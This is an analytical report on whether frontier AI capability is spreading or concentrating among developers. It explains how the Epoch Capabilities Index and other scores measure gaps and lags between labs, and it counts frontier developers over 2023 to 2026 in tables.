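# Is frontier AI capability spreading to more developers or fewer? Capability gaps, counts of developers and platform licensing deals

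## What does it mean for frontier AI capability to spread or to concentrate?

A general-purpose AI model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, from writing software to summarising legal documents. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The frontier at any date is the highest capability score that a publicly available model has reached. This score normally comes from a capability index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single number. One such index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Frontier models score at or near the frontier, and a frontier developer is an organisation whose best model is within a stated distance of it. Any count of frontier developers has to state this distance, because a larger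 one includes more organisations.

Competition authorities, governments and safety researchers want to know whether the ability to build frontier AI models is spreading to more organisations or concentrating in fewer, but they do not always mean the same thing by the question.

### What a frontier model takes to build

Developers need computing power, data and skilled people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how they use these resources. Developers first gather and clean a very large set of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, they run the model on this data and adjust its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less computation and much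 more human labour. A model's training compute is the amount of computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

The same experts put the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. In his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski writes that the all-in cost of each new version of a frontier model reaches into the billions. The two figures probably cover different things, since most of a leading developer's research computing goes to experiments rather than the final training run. Total budgets have grown very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

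Researchers are expensive too. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Training produces a file of weights, which the developer may or may not release to the public. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A closed model is one that people can use only through a service that its developer or a partner runs, such as a chat application or a programming interface that other companies' software sends requests to.

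The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that outsiders can adapt an open-weight model but cannot reproduce it, because they lack the training data and other components. But the producer cannot revoke access to weights that someone has downloaded or see what that person does with them.

### Four things that can spread

The word "spread" runs together four questions.

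1. Who can train a frontier model? Only an organisation that can assemble the chips, data and staff.
2. Who holds the weights? The developer, any partner to whom it gives a copy and, if the model is open-weight, anyone who cares to download it.
3. Who can use the model? Everyone with an account, or with a device or program that has the model inside it.
4. Whose product reaches the public? The company whose assistant people open each day may have built none of the model behind it.

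Access to frontier models can spread even as fewer organisations are able to train them. Suppose a phone maker has an assistant that people find weak, and pays an AI developer for a better model to put inside it, much as Apple agreed to do with Google in 2026. Everyone with one of its recent phones immediately gains access to a strong model, but the number of organisations able to train such a model stays the same. That number may fall later if the phone maker stops building its own models.

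The contract determines whether the weights stay on the developer's servers or move to the phone maker's. The public sees an assistant under the phone maker's name, so a count of assistants would include one more strong competitor even though the number of developers has not changed.

In this report, a platform is a company that controls a device, an operating system or a widely used application through which people reach an AI assistant. A licensing deal is a contract that lets a platform use another developer's model or build its own models from it. The developer that provides the model is the supplier, and the platform that pays for it is the licensee.

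Weights can also spread or concentrate independently of the other three. When a developer publishes a strong open-weight model, thousands of people may have the weights within days without having learned to train such a model. If a developer stopped publishing its weights, fewer people would hold a frontier-class model, but the number of capable developers would stay the same. Ho's essay describes Meta wavering over whether to publish. Meta argued publicly for open models in July 2024 and was reportedly preparing a closed one by April 2026, though it also said it would eventually offer open versions.

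The United Nations panel applies a similar distinction to countries. It warns that a country that relies on foreign models may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit. By the panel's figures, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, in far more countries than produce these models.

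### A fixed bar and a moving bar

The number of frontier AI developers can grow by one measure but not by another in the same year. One measure counts the organisations that have passed a fixed level of capability, and the other counts those within a given distance of whichever model leads at the time.

A developer can pass a fixed level of capability and still be behind the frontier, as the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, shows. Korinek and Vipra (2024) write in *Concentrating Intelligence* that GPT-4 had a significant lead over every rival in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that scored above the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers users prefer. But the best model by then scored 154 points above the original GPT-4, which under the leaderboard's formula means that users would prefer its answer over GPT-4's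 about 71 per cent of the time.

A fixed level of AI capability gets easier to reach over time because the cost of reaching it falls. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give an example from image recognition. Training a classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard set of photographs cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better chips and algorithms both contributed to the drop.

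Pilz and his co-authors call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same improvements let everyone do more with the money they already have, including whoever has the most. So the number of organisations past any fixed level of capability can rise year after year while the leaders stay just as far ahead.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts model counts for both bars, measuring models by training compute rather than a capability score. Its fixed bar is 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The paper projects total world AI compute, allocates a share of it to training released models, and divides that share between large and small runs in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The median forecast is 165 models above the threshold by the end of 2028,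 with a 90 per cent interval from 103 to 306.

Their moving threshold covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. The median forecast for the number of new models above it stays between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

The total of 165 is cumulative and the 14 to 16 are yearly, so the contrast looks starker than it is. Subtracting each year's median from the next year's gives a fairer comparison. On that basis, about 22 new models cross the fixed bar in 2025 and about 48 in 2028, so the yearly count still more than doubles while the other stays flat at 14 to 16.

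There is some reason to doubt the flat line, though. Kumar and Manning assume that compute is divided between large and small runs in the same pattern every year, and that assumption more or less produces a steady count near the top. The historical counts vary more. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. These are also counts of models, and one developer may release several.

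The same forecast shows why a count of frontier models should always state how far below the largest training run it extends. The median is 6 to 8 models a year within half an order of magnitude of the largest run (roughly a factor of three) and 20 to 24 within one and a half orders (roughly a factor of thirty). An analyst could accurately report any of these as the "number of frontier models".

### Why the answer matters

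Forecasters care about the answer partly because it determines how many organisations a rule has to cover. A law that applies to every model above a fixed amount of compute covers more models each year, and Kumar and Manning warn that this could strain regulators' capacity to enforce it. A threshold that moves with the leader keeps the number small, but it exempts models that were dangerous enough to be covered two years earlier. If frontier-level capability spreads very widely, a rule may need a great many actors to comply, or it may have to be enforced through chips. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that enforcement through chips would take substantial new technology and political will.

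The answer also helps to judge how long a lead lasts. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities, such as skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, to appear first in the models of the largest spenders and to reach others later. Until then, the leaders can use their better models defensively, for instance to find and repair flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They would have ample time for this with a two-year lead but very little with a three-month one. Even a long lead may not help in some fields, such as biotechnology, which Pilz and colleagues suggest may greatly favour the attacker.

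How soon a dangerous capability becomes widely available depends mostly on who holds the weights. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without knowing how to train one, and the developer cannot recall it. According to the October 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill scores where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. People worried about misuse therefore need to track the best open-weight model, while people drafting duties for developers need to know how many developers can train frontier models.

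### Two positions

Many economists and some AI researchers hold that costs push the field towards a few firms. Vipra and Korinek (2023) set out the classic form of this argument in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. A developer pays for training once, and each additional user costs it very little. The firm with the most users can spread its training costs over more customers, while a newcomer has to spend a comparable sum and recover it from fewer. Economists call an industry with this cost structure a natural monopoly. Scarce talent, data and chips make entry harder still.

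More recent evidence supports the premise about cost. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and he doubts that cleverer methods can make up for a tenfold shortfall. Konwinski adds that universities, which produced many of the field's founding ideas, have little access to the systems that companies have built on those ideas.

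Others look at the same costs and observe that followers keep arriving within months. Vipra and Korinek's own later work is a good witness here. Having described one dominant model in 2023, they found fierce competition a year on. They were struck by xAI, Elon Musk's company, which had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding, and they took this as a sign that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. (They still expect economies of scale to favour concentration later.)

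Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, although their share may grow. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average.

There is also a theoretical case that lagging developers can catch up. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a leader whose training budget grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who spends the same $1,000 every year. Cheaper chips and better algorithms help both, nearly quadrupling the effective compute that the fixed budget buys each year.

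Returns to compute diminish. Under the scaling law the paper uses, ten times more compute removes only about 30 per cent of the prediction error that training can remove, so the leader's advantage rises, peaks and then shrinks towards zero. The paper's data support this only in part. The gap between the best model overall and the best in a fixed price band closed, but the gap for open models of a fixed size looked constant or growing. The paper calls the evidence on open models inconclusive.

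Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, working with Fogelson and Brown, then found that the result depends almost entirely on the measure. On any measure with a ceiling, such as a test with a maximum score of 100 per cent, the gap between a leader and a follower eventually closes because both end up near the top. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap persists unless the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Fogelson and colleagues expect capability to concentrate in some kinds of work and spread in others.

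They illustrate this with two software engineers who use AI agents to write code. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each batch to be correct. Once nearly every batch is correct, a larger model offers this engineer almost no benefit. The other wants the agent to work alone on the longest task it can finish. There is always a longer task, so this engineer keeps paying for the leader's model.

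## How is the distance between AI developers measured?

Measuring how far one AI developer trails another requires a score for each developer's best model and a rule for converting two scores into a distance. A single test cannot provide useful scores for long. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, because the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer distinguishes between them. A test hard enough for the leading models of 2026 would have given most models of 2023 a score near zero, so it could not have ranked those either. Capability indices address this by combining many tests, easy and hard, into one scale.

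### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI is calculated from a large, incomplete table of test results. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the table covers 59 tests, from school arithmetic to software engineering and hacking, and yields scores for 264 models. Epoch runs some of the tests itself, takes other results from independent leaderboards, and copies some older results from developers' reports. It puts every result on a scale from 0 to 1 and adjusts for lucky guesses and faulty questions.

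Simple averaging would not work on such a table. A weak model that had only attempted easy tests would come out ahead of a strong one that had only attempted hard ones. Epoch instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. One formula connects them:

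expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the expected score changes on either side of that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

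The formula can also be run backwards, to work out capabilities and difficulties from scores. A model that scores 80 per cent on ARC-AGI must have a capability of about 152. If the same model scores 20 per cent on a new benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the new benchmark's difficulty must be about 166. A second model that scores 50 per cent on the new benchmark then has a capability of about 166, which puts it 14 points ahead of the first model even if it has never attempted ARC-AGI. Real scores are noisy, and in a chain like this an error in one estimate would carry into the next. Epoch therefore estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at the same time, choosing the values that best fit the whole table of scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the same kind of joint fit to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations.

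Epoch uses nothing else in the estimate. It makes no assumption about how capability relates to a model's release date, developer or training compute, so anyone can check the scores against those factors without circular reasoning.

The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, multiplied by the slope. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would not change its predictions, and neither would doubling the whole scale and halving every slope. The zero point and the size of a unit are therefore arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A score is meaningful only relative to other scores, and the scale has no maximum.

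A gap between two scores on the index corresponds to a difference in expected benchmark results. By the formula, a leader at 158 should score about 93 per cent on ARC-AGI and a follower at 150 about 72 per cent. On WeirdML, their expected scores are 73 and 59 per cent. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also relates the index to the time horizon measured by METR, an independent evaluator. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes about half the time. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, an 8-point gap would be about a threefold difference in task length, though the rate may have changed since.

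### What can move a score

Several of Epoch's choices affect how far apart two developers appear. The index uses each model's highest result on each benchmark across all its settings, such as the amount of reasoning it does before answering. It therefore compares models at their best, regardless of cost, which benefits a developer that sells a very expensive version of its model. The index also requires at least four results between 10 and 90 per cent, which leaves out some strong models that few people have tested.

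Scores also change after publication because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in. Epoch AI warns in its FAQ that values "may shift slightly", but some shifts are larger. In the table for its October 2025 analysis, it scored Kimi K2, a July 2025 model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, at 134.84. In the table for its 2026 analysis, it scored the same model at 140.60. GPT-5 stood at 150 in both, so the measured gap shrank from about 15 points to about 9 although neither model had changed. Two scores are only comparable if they come from the same fit.

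Epoch changed its fitting procedure in November 2026. The earlier version produced a single best estimate for each model, and Epoch estimated the uncertainty by refitting the index on randomly resampled data. The new version is Bayesian and produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch publishes the average with a 90 per cent interval. Álvarez and Barry (2026) write in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch switched to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to allow direct comparison between models.

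Under the new version's formula, no finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100 per cent, so Epoch treats a perfect result as 99.9 per cent. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9 per cent corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99 per cent to one 22 points above it. A model's other results dilute the effect, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the index still depends on the value chosen.

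### Other ways to score models

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes two indices. Its Intelligence Index is useful for ranking new releases against one another, as Raschka (2026) explains in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, but its tests change between versions. If the firm replaces an easy test with a hard one, a model's score could fall from 60 to 45 even though the model has not got worse, so a single trend line across both versions would show a false decline. Raschka therefore measures changes over time with the firm's Progress Index, which keeps models from different years on a common scale. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the Progress Index on 3 December 2026. The index has its own units, so this score cannot be compared with ECI scores in the 150s.

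Arena, which grew out of the LMSYS leaderboard, ranks models by users' votes instead of fixed tests. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then chooses ratings so that the difference between any two models' ratings predicts how often users prefer one to the other. On the usual scale, the higher-rated model's expected share of votes is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the rating difference. The best model of November 2024 led the original GPT-4 by 154 points, which corresponds to an expected 71 per cent of votes.

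The formula has the same form as Epoch's, with a rival model in place of a benchmark, but it uses people's votes instead of benchmark scores. Voters reward answers they like, including for tone and layout, and they may not be able to tell which answer to a hard technical question is right. Two models can perform equally well on everyday requests but very differently on a day's worth of programming. Epoch leaves Arena-style ratings out of the ECI because its method needs scores between 0 and 1, not because of these limitations.

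An index built on hard tests is probably a better measure of the distance between frontier developers than Arena ratings, which are more useful for judging whether people would notice a difference between two models.

### Score gap and lag

On a common scale, a follower's distance from the frontier can be measured in points or in time. The score gap is the difference in index points on the same day. The lag is how long the follower takes to reach a score after the frontier does. On a graph of score against date, the score gap is the vertical distance between the two curves and the lag is the horizontal distance.

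How a score gap converts to a time gap depends on how fast the frontier is improving. If the frontier rises by 12 points a year, a follower that is 6 points behind is about six months behind. If the frontier speeds up to 24 points a year, the same 6 points amount to about three months. A follower that stays exactly six months behind during this speed-up ends up 12 points behind instead of 6, so the distance is stable in time but wider in points.

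Lag also depends on the day of measurement. Raschka counts the days between a closed model first reaching or exceeding an open-weight model's score and the open-weight model's weights becoming public. This is the lag at release. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, it was 64 days, measured from when Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because Moonshot had released nothing better. The lag on any day after release is the running lag.

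A graph of the running lag has a sawtooth shape. The lag grows by one day every day, drops suddenly when the follower releases a stronger model, then grows again. New releases by the leader widen the score gap but do not change the lag, because they do not alter the date on which the frontier first reached the follower's score.

The average running lag therefore depends on the time between releases. Suppose a follower's models always arrive 60 days behind the frontier, and it releases one every 90 days. Its running lag swings between 60 and 150 days and averages 105. If it released a model every 30 days at the same 60-day lag, the average would be 75. A published average of the running lag will always be longer than the typical lag at release, and comparing the two can produce a false trend.

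### A worked case: Kimi K2.6

In the table that Epoch published with its 2026 analysis, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an index score of 151.60. The earliest closed model in the table with a higher score is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.45. The best closed model before that was GPT-5 Pro, released on 7 October 2025, which scored 150.21. By these point estimates, Kimi K2.6 lagged by 153 days, or about five months, at release.

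Some strong closed models from 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, appear in the table without a score. If one of them was really above 151.60, the true lag was longer.

The table below adds Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.22 on the index. The frontier had passed that level on 7 August 2025 with GPT-5.

| Date in 2026 | Moonshot's best model | Frontier model | Score gap | Lag |
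|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.19) | 5.97 | 173 days |
| 19 April | Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.73) | 9.51 | 255 days |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.73) | 6.13 | 153 days |
| 23 April | Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.35) | 7.75 | 156 days |

Moonshot's lag fell by more than three months overnight. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the score gap from 6.13 to 7.75 points but increased the lag by only those three days. Moonshot's distance from the frontier that week therefore depended on the date and on whether it was measured in time or in points.

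Kimi K2.5 also shows why point estimates alone are an unreliable way to measure a lag. It scored 0.09 points above OpenAI's o3-pro, the frontier model in June 2025 at 148.13, so its lag counts from GPT-5's release in August. If o3-pro had scored a tenth of a point more, the lag would have counted from June and been 231 days instead of 173. Because the frontier rises in steps, a tiny difference in score can change the lag by the full time between two frontier releases. Epoch puts the uncertainty on these scores at several points in each direction.

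### Epoch AI's lag method

Epoch's answer is to ask whether a past frontier model was clearly better than the follower, and to treat anything less than clearly better as a match. For its 2026 figure it applied this to open-weight models as a group, on every day from 1 January to 28 May:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available on that day.
2. Take the record of which model held the frontier on each earlier date.
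3. Build many alternative versions of the index. For each one, draw benchmark results at random from the full set, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original, then refit the index. Statisticians call this a bootstrap.
4. In each version, compare the open-weight model's score with the score of each past frontier model.
5. Count the open-weight model as having caught up with a past frontier model if it wins in at least 5 per cent of the versions.
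6. Find the most recent date on which it had caught up with the frontier model of the time. The lag for that day is the number of days since then.

Epoch then averages the daily figures. Because it measures every day and not only release days, its published average is a running lag.

Step 4 compares models within each version of the index to remove the movement that their scores share. Nearly all the leading models have intervals that reach about 3 points below their score and 8 above it, probably because their scores rise and fall together as the resampled tests stretch or squeeze the top of the scale. Comparing two models within the same version leaves only the differences that bear on which is better. The overlap between the published intervals for Kimi K2.6 (148.44 to 159.28) and GPT-5.5 Pro (155.79 to 167.47) therefore doesn't by itself show that Kimi K2.6 could be the better model.

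Under the 5 per cent rule, an open-weight model counts as having caught up with a past leader even if it loses to that leader in 94 of 100 versions. Epoch also tried a stricter rule, under which the open-weight model's own score has to be higher than the leader's. The average lag for 2026 then grew from four months to six. Because the choice of rule makes a two-month difference, either figure is incomplete without the rule used to calculate it.

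The five-month lag given above for Kimi K2.6 comes from comparing point estimates, as the stricter rule does. Under the 5 per cent rule, the lag depends on how often Kimi K2.6 beats the models just above it. If it beats Gemini 3 Pro often enough but not GPT-5.2 Pro, which became the frontier model on 11 December, the lag at release falls to about 130 days. If it also beats GPT-5.2 Pro often enough, the lag falls to about 75 days.

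Under this rule, a follower with few test results can look closer to the frontier than a well-tested one with the same score. Other things equal, having fewer results makes a model's score more uncertain, and a more uncertain score wins more often by luck.

The better rule depends on the question. The generous rule is useful for estimating when a dangerous skill might first be available to anyone who can download a model, since it gives the earliest plausible date. The stricter rule seems more sensible to me for deciding whether a follower can compete with the leaders. Neither rule corrects for models that developers keep private, or for the possibility that some developers tune their models to public benchmarks.

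### Counting developers

A lag or a score gap describes only one follower. The simplest measure of the whole field is a count of developers within a set distance of the frontier, in points or months. In Epoch's table for 23 April 2026, two developers are within 3 points of the frontier and six are within 8, counting the leader. Because 3 points is smaller than the uncertainty on most of the scores, a developer can move in or out of the 3-point count when Epoch refits the index.

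A count treats a developer just inside the limit as equal to the leader. Economists' standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl index, gives more weight to larger firms. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. If three firms have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The index is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten equal firms. If the largest of the three firms takes 10 percentage points from the smallest, the shares become 60, 30 and 10 per cent and the index rises to 0.46, although there are still three firms. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same index, which is about 2.6 in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

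Applied to AI, the Herfindahl index measures how customers are divided among developers, and customers choose for many reasons besides capability, including price, habit and which assistant came with their phone. If one developer has 80 per cent of users because its assistant is the default on most devices, and four others have 5 per cent each, the index is 0.65, close to a monopoly. Yet the best models of all five could be within 2 points of one another, and a count of frontier developers would then give five. The index can also hide a large capability gap. Three developers might split the market evenly because two sell cheap models that are good enough for most people, while the third is far ahead on hard work that few people need.

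The result also depends on whether an analyst counts shares by assistant or by model, and licensing deals make that choice difficult. Suppose a phone maker's assistant has 40 per cent of users, an AI developer's own assistant has 30 per cent, and a third company's has 30 per cent. The index is 0.34 when counted by assistant. If the phone maker's assistant runs on the AI developer's model, the shares by model are 70 and 30 per cent, and the index is 0.58.

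## How many developers are at the frontier, and has the number grown?

In September 2023, OpenAI was the only developer at the frontier. Its GPT-4 was clearly ahead, and according to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI also had most of the market. The number of developers close to the leader had grown by mid-2024, but it has since risen and fallen with no clear trend.

### Past a fixed bar

Korinek and Vipra counted 16 labs scoring above the original GPT-4 in November 2024. That count can only rise, because a lab that passes a fixed score stays counted even if it never releases another model, so it doesn't show how close the race is.

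Epoch AI's ECI data of 1 September 2026 give the original GPT-4 a score of 126.19. By 4 November 2024, the date of the leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used, six labs had a model above that score: OpenAI itself, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. That is far fewer than the 16 on the leaderboard, partly because its voters compare chat answers, which are easier to match than results on hard tests, and partly because Epoch has no scores for some models of the time. By the end of August 2026, Epoch's data showed 14 labs above GPT-4's score.

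Labs caught up with GPT-5 much faster than with GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the tenth lab to pass its score, Moonshot, did so 28 months later. GPT-5 set a bar of 150 in August 2025, and ten labs, including OpenAI, had reached it within 12 months, by 31 July 2026. Some of the difference comes from incomplete data, since Moonshot's first scored model dates from July 2025 and the company may have passed GPT-4 earlier. Two of the ten labs also cleared 150 by less than a point, but I doubt that these flaws account for a gap of 16 months.

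Korinek and Vipra also compared the models at the top of the leaderboard on 4 November 2024, when OpenAI's best model was rated 1340, Google's 1303, xAI's 1290 and Anthropic's 1286. At those ratings, users would prefer OpenAI's answer to Google's only about 55 per cent of the time, and to Anthropic's about 58 per cent. All four labs had released or updated their top model within three months. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 seven times since March 2023 and cut the cost of its output by 92 per cent. Many observers thought that prices barely covered running costs, which Korinek and Vipra liken to Bertrand competition, where sellers of near-identical goods undercut one another until price falls to cost. OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than anyone else.

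The gap between the leading labs widened on 17 December 2024, when OpenAI released o1. It was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and it scored 7.5 points higher on Epoch's index than the best model from any other lab.

### Within reach of the leader

When GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 at 150.00, the best models of the other labs were, on Epoch's September 2026 figures:

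- xAI's Grok 4 at 146.91
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 145.84
- Alibaba's Qwen3 at 144.77
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 144.44
- DeepSeek's R1 at 141.97

OpenAI, xAI and Google were within 5 points. Alibaba and Anthropic were within 8 points, bringing the total to five developers, and DeepSeek missed the 8-point cutoff by 0.03 points.

The table below repeats the analysis for eight dates, using the same September 2026 data. The last column counts developers by running lag. For a lab that has held the lead, the lag starts on the day another lab's model overtook it.

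| Date | Leading model | Within 5 points | Within 8 points | Lag of six months or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2023 | GPT-4 (126.19) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 31 July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.00) | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 31 December 2024 | o1 (142.67) | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (150.00) | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 31 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.07) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 22 April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55) | 3 | 7 | 7 |
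| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.71) | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 31 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.48) | 2 | 8 | 5 |

Every column rises between September 2023 and July 2024. After that I can't find a trend in any of them, and the choice of dates can suggest either growth or decline. One could report growth from two developers to eight by comparing December 2024 with August 2026, or a fall from six to one by comparing July 2024 with April 2026.

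The two rows for April 2026 are a day apart. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on the 23rd, and the number of developers within 8 points dropped from seven to three, although no lab's model had got worse. Three developers were also within 8 points on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. No model beat Fable 5 before the end of August, and in the four weeks from 16 July, Moonshot, Alibaba, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek each released a model that brought them within 8 points. The count therefore depends heavily on how recently the top score rose. The highest count in the table, eight, comes from a date when the top score had not risen for twelve weeks.

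Counting by lag avoids the overnight drops, but it hides differences in score when the frontier jumps. The frontier rose from 130.00 to 136.64 in a single step in September 2024, so every model between those two scores has the same lag. As a result, the six developers in the December 2024 row include Microsoft, whose small model Phi-4 was more than 11 points behind o1.

Epoch estimates that the frontier advanced 6 points a year with the older kind of model and has advanced 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. At those rates, a 5-point gap equalled about ten months of progress in mid-2024 and equals about four now. A fixed 5-point limit is therefore much harder to meet than it was, which partly explains the fall from six developers in July 2024 to two in August 2026.

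#### How much the chosen distance matters

At the end of August 2026, two developers were within 5 points of Fable 5, four within 6, six within 7 and eight within 8. The ninth, the Chinese lab Zhipu AI, was 10.5 points back. Across the cutoffs an analyst might plausibly pick, each extra point adds two developers to the count.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 missed the 5-point limit by 0.15 points, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash missed it by 0.36. If Fable 5 had scored half a point lower, four developers would have been within 5 points. The scores are uncertain by more than half a point. Epoch's 90 per cent interval runs from 159.33 to 165.76 for Fable 5 and from 154.74 to 159.70 for Kimi K3.

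Refitting the index can change whether the number of frontier developers appears to have fallen. In the May 2026 version of Epoch AI's table, four developers were within 5 points of GPT-5 in August 2025 and six were within 8. The counts were the same on 23 April 2026, when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within 5 points of the leading model and xAI and Moonshot were within 8. In the September version, the count within 5 points fell from three to one over the same period, and the count within 8 fell from five to three. Between the two versions, new test results raised GPT-5.5 Pro's score by 2.4 points and lowered that of Meta's Muse Spark by 2.6, which moved Meta from 4 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro to 9.

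The high counts may be overstated. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than others do. Moonshot and DeepSeek, two of the eight in August, usually publish their weights, so they may be further behind than their scores suggest.

I put most weight on the lag column, because it changes slowly and does not depend on the pace of the frontier. Its count has ranged from three to seven developers since mid-2024, so I would say about five were at the frontier over that period, with no steady growth.

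### Who has held the lead

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have ever had the top score on this index. All three are American, and Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has also been American.

GPT-4 was the leading model for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between then and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Of those, o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

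Seventeen leaders in 28 months sounds like a free-for-all, but the count is of models. In the September data, eight of the 17 changes were OpenAI overtaking itself. The lead passed from one lab to another nine times:

- Anthropic took it from OpenAI in February 2024, June 2024 and June 2026.
- Google took it from OpenAI in March and November 2025.
- OpenAI took it back each time except the last.

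OpenAI held the top score for 1,020 of the 1,267 days from GPT-4's release to 1 September 2026, or about 80 per cent. Anthropic held it for 208 days and Google for 39.

Most of those handovers were narrow. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, while the interval on GPT-4's score was more than 9 points wide. Only one of the nine, to OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, had a margin above 3 points. Epoch counts any increase as a change at the top, and says several leads would last somewhat longer if it required a statistically significant difference. The latest handover depends on the version of the index. In July 2026, Epoch still scored GPT-5.5 Pro above Fable 5, by 161.29 to 161.00. By September, Fable 5 was ahead by 0.77. On the July scores, OpenAI's share of days in the lead would be 87 per cent.

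Frequent changes of leader are therefore weak evidence that the frontier is spreading. They show that two rivals have been able to match OpenAI for a few weeks or months at a time. No fourth lab has joined these three since 2023, although xAI came within 0.6 points of the lead in July 2025.

### Arrivals, returns and departures

The next table shows each lab's position on 31 August 2026 and its shortest and longest lags since January 2025, or since its first scored model if that came later. I calculated the lags from Epoch's release dates and point estimates and rounded them to whole months.

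| Developer | Best model | Score (90 per cent interval) | Points behind | Shortest and longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 (159.33–165.76) | 0 | 0 to 7 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 (158.95–164.88) | 0.8 | 0 to 3 months |
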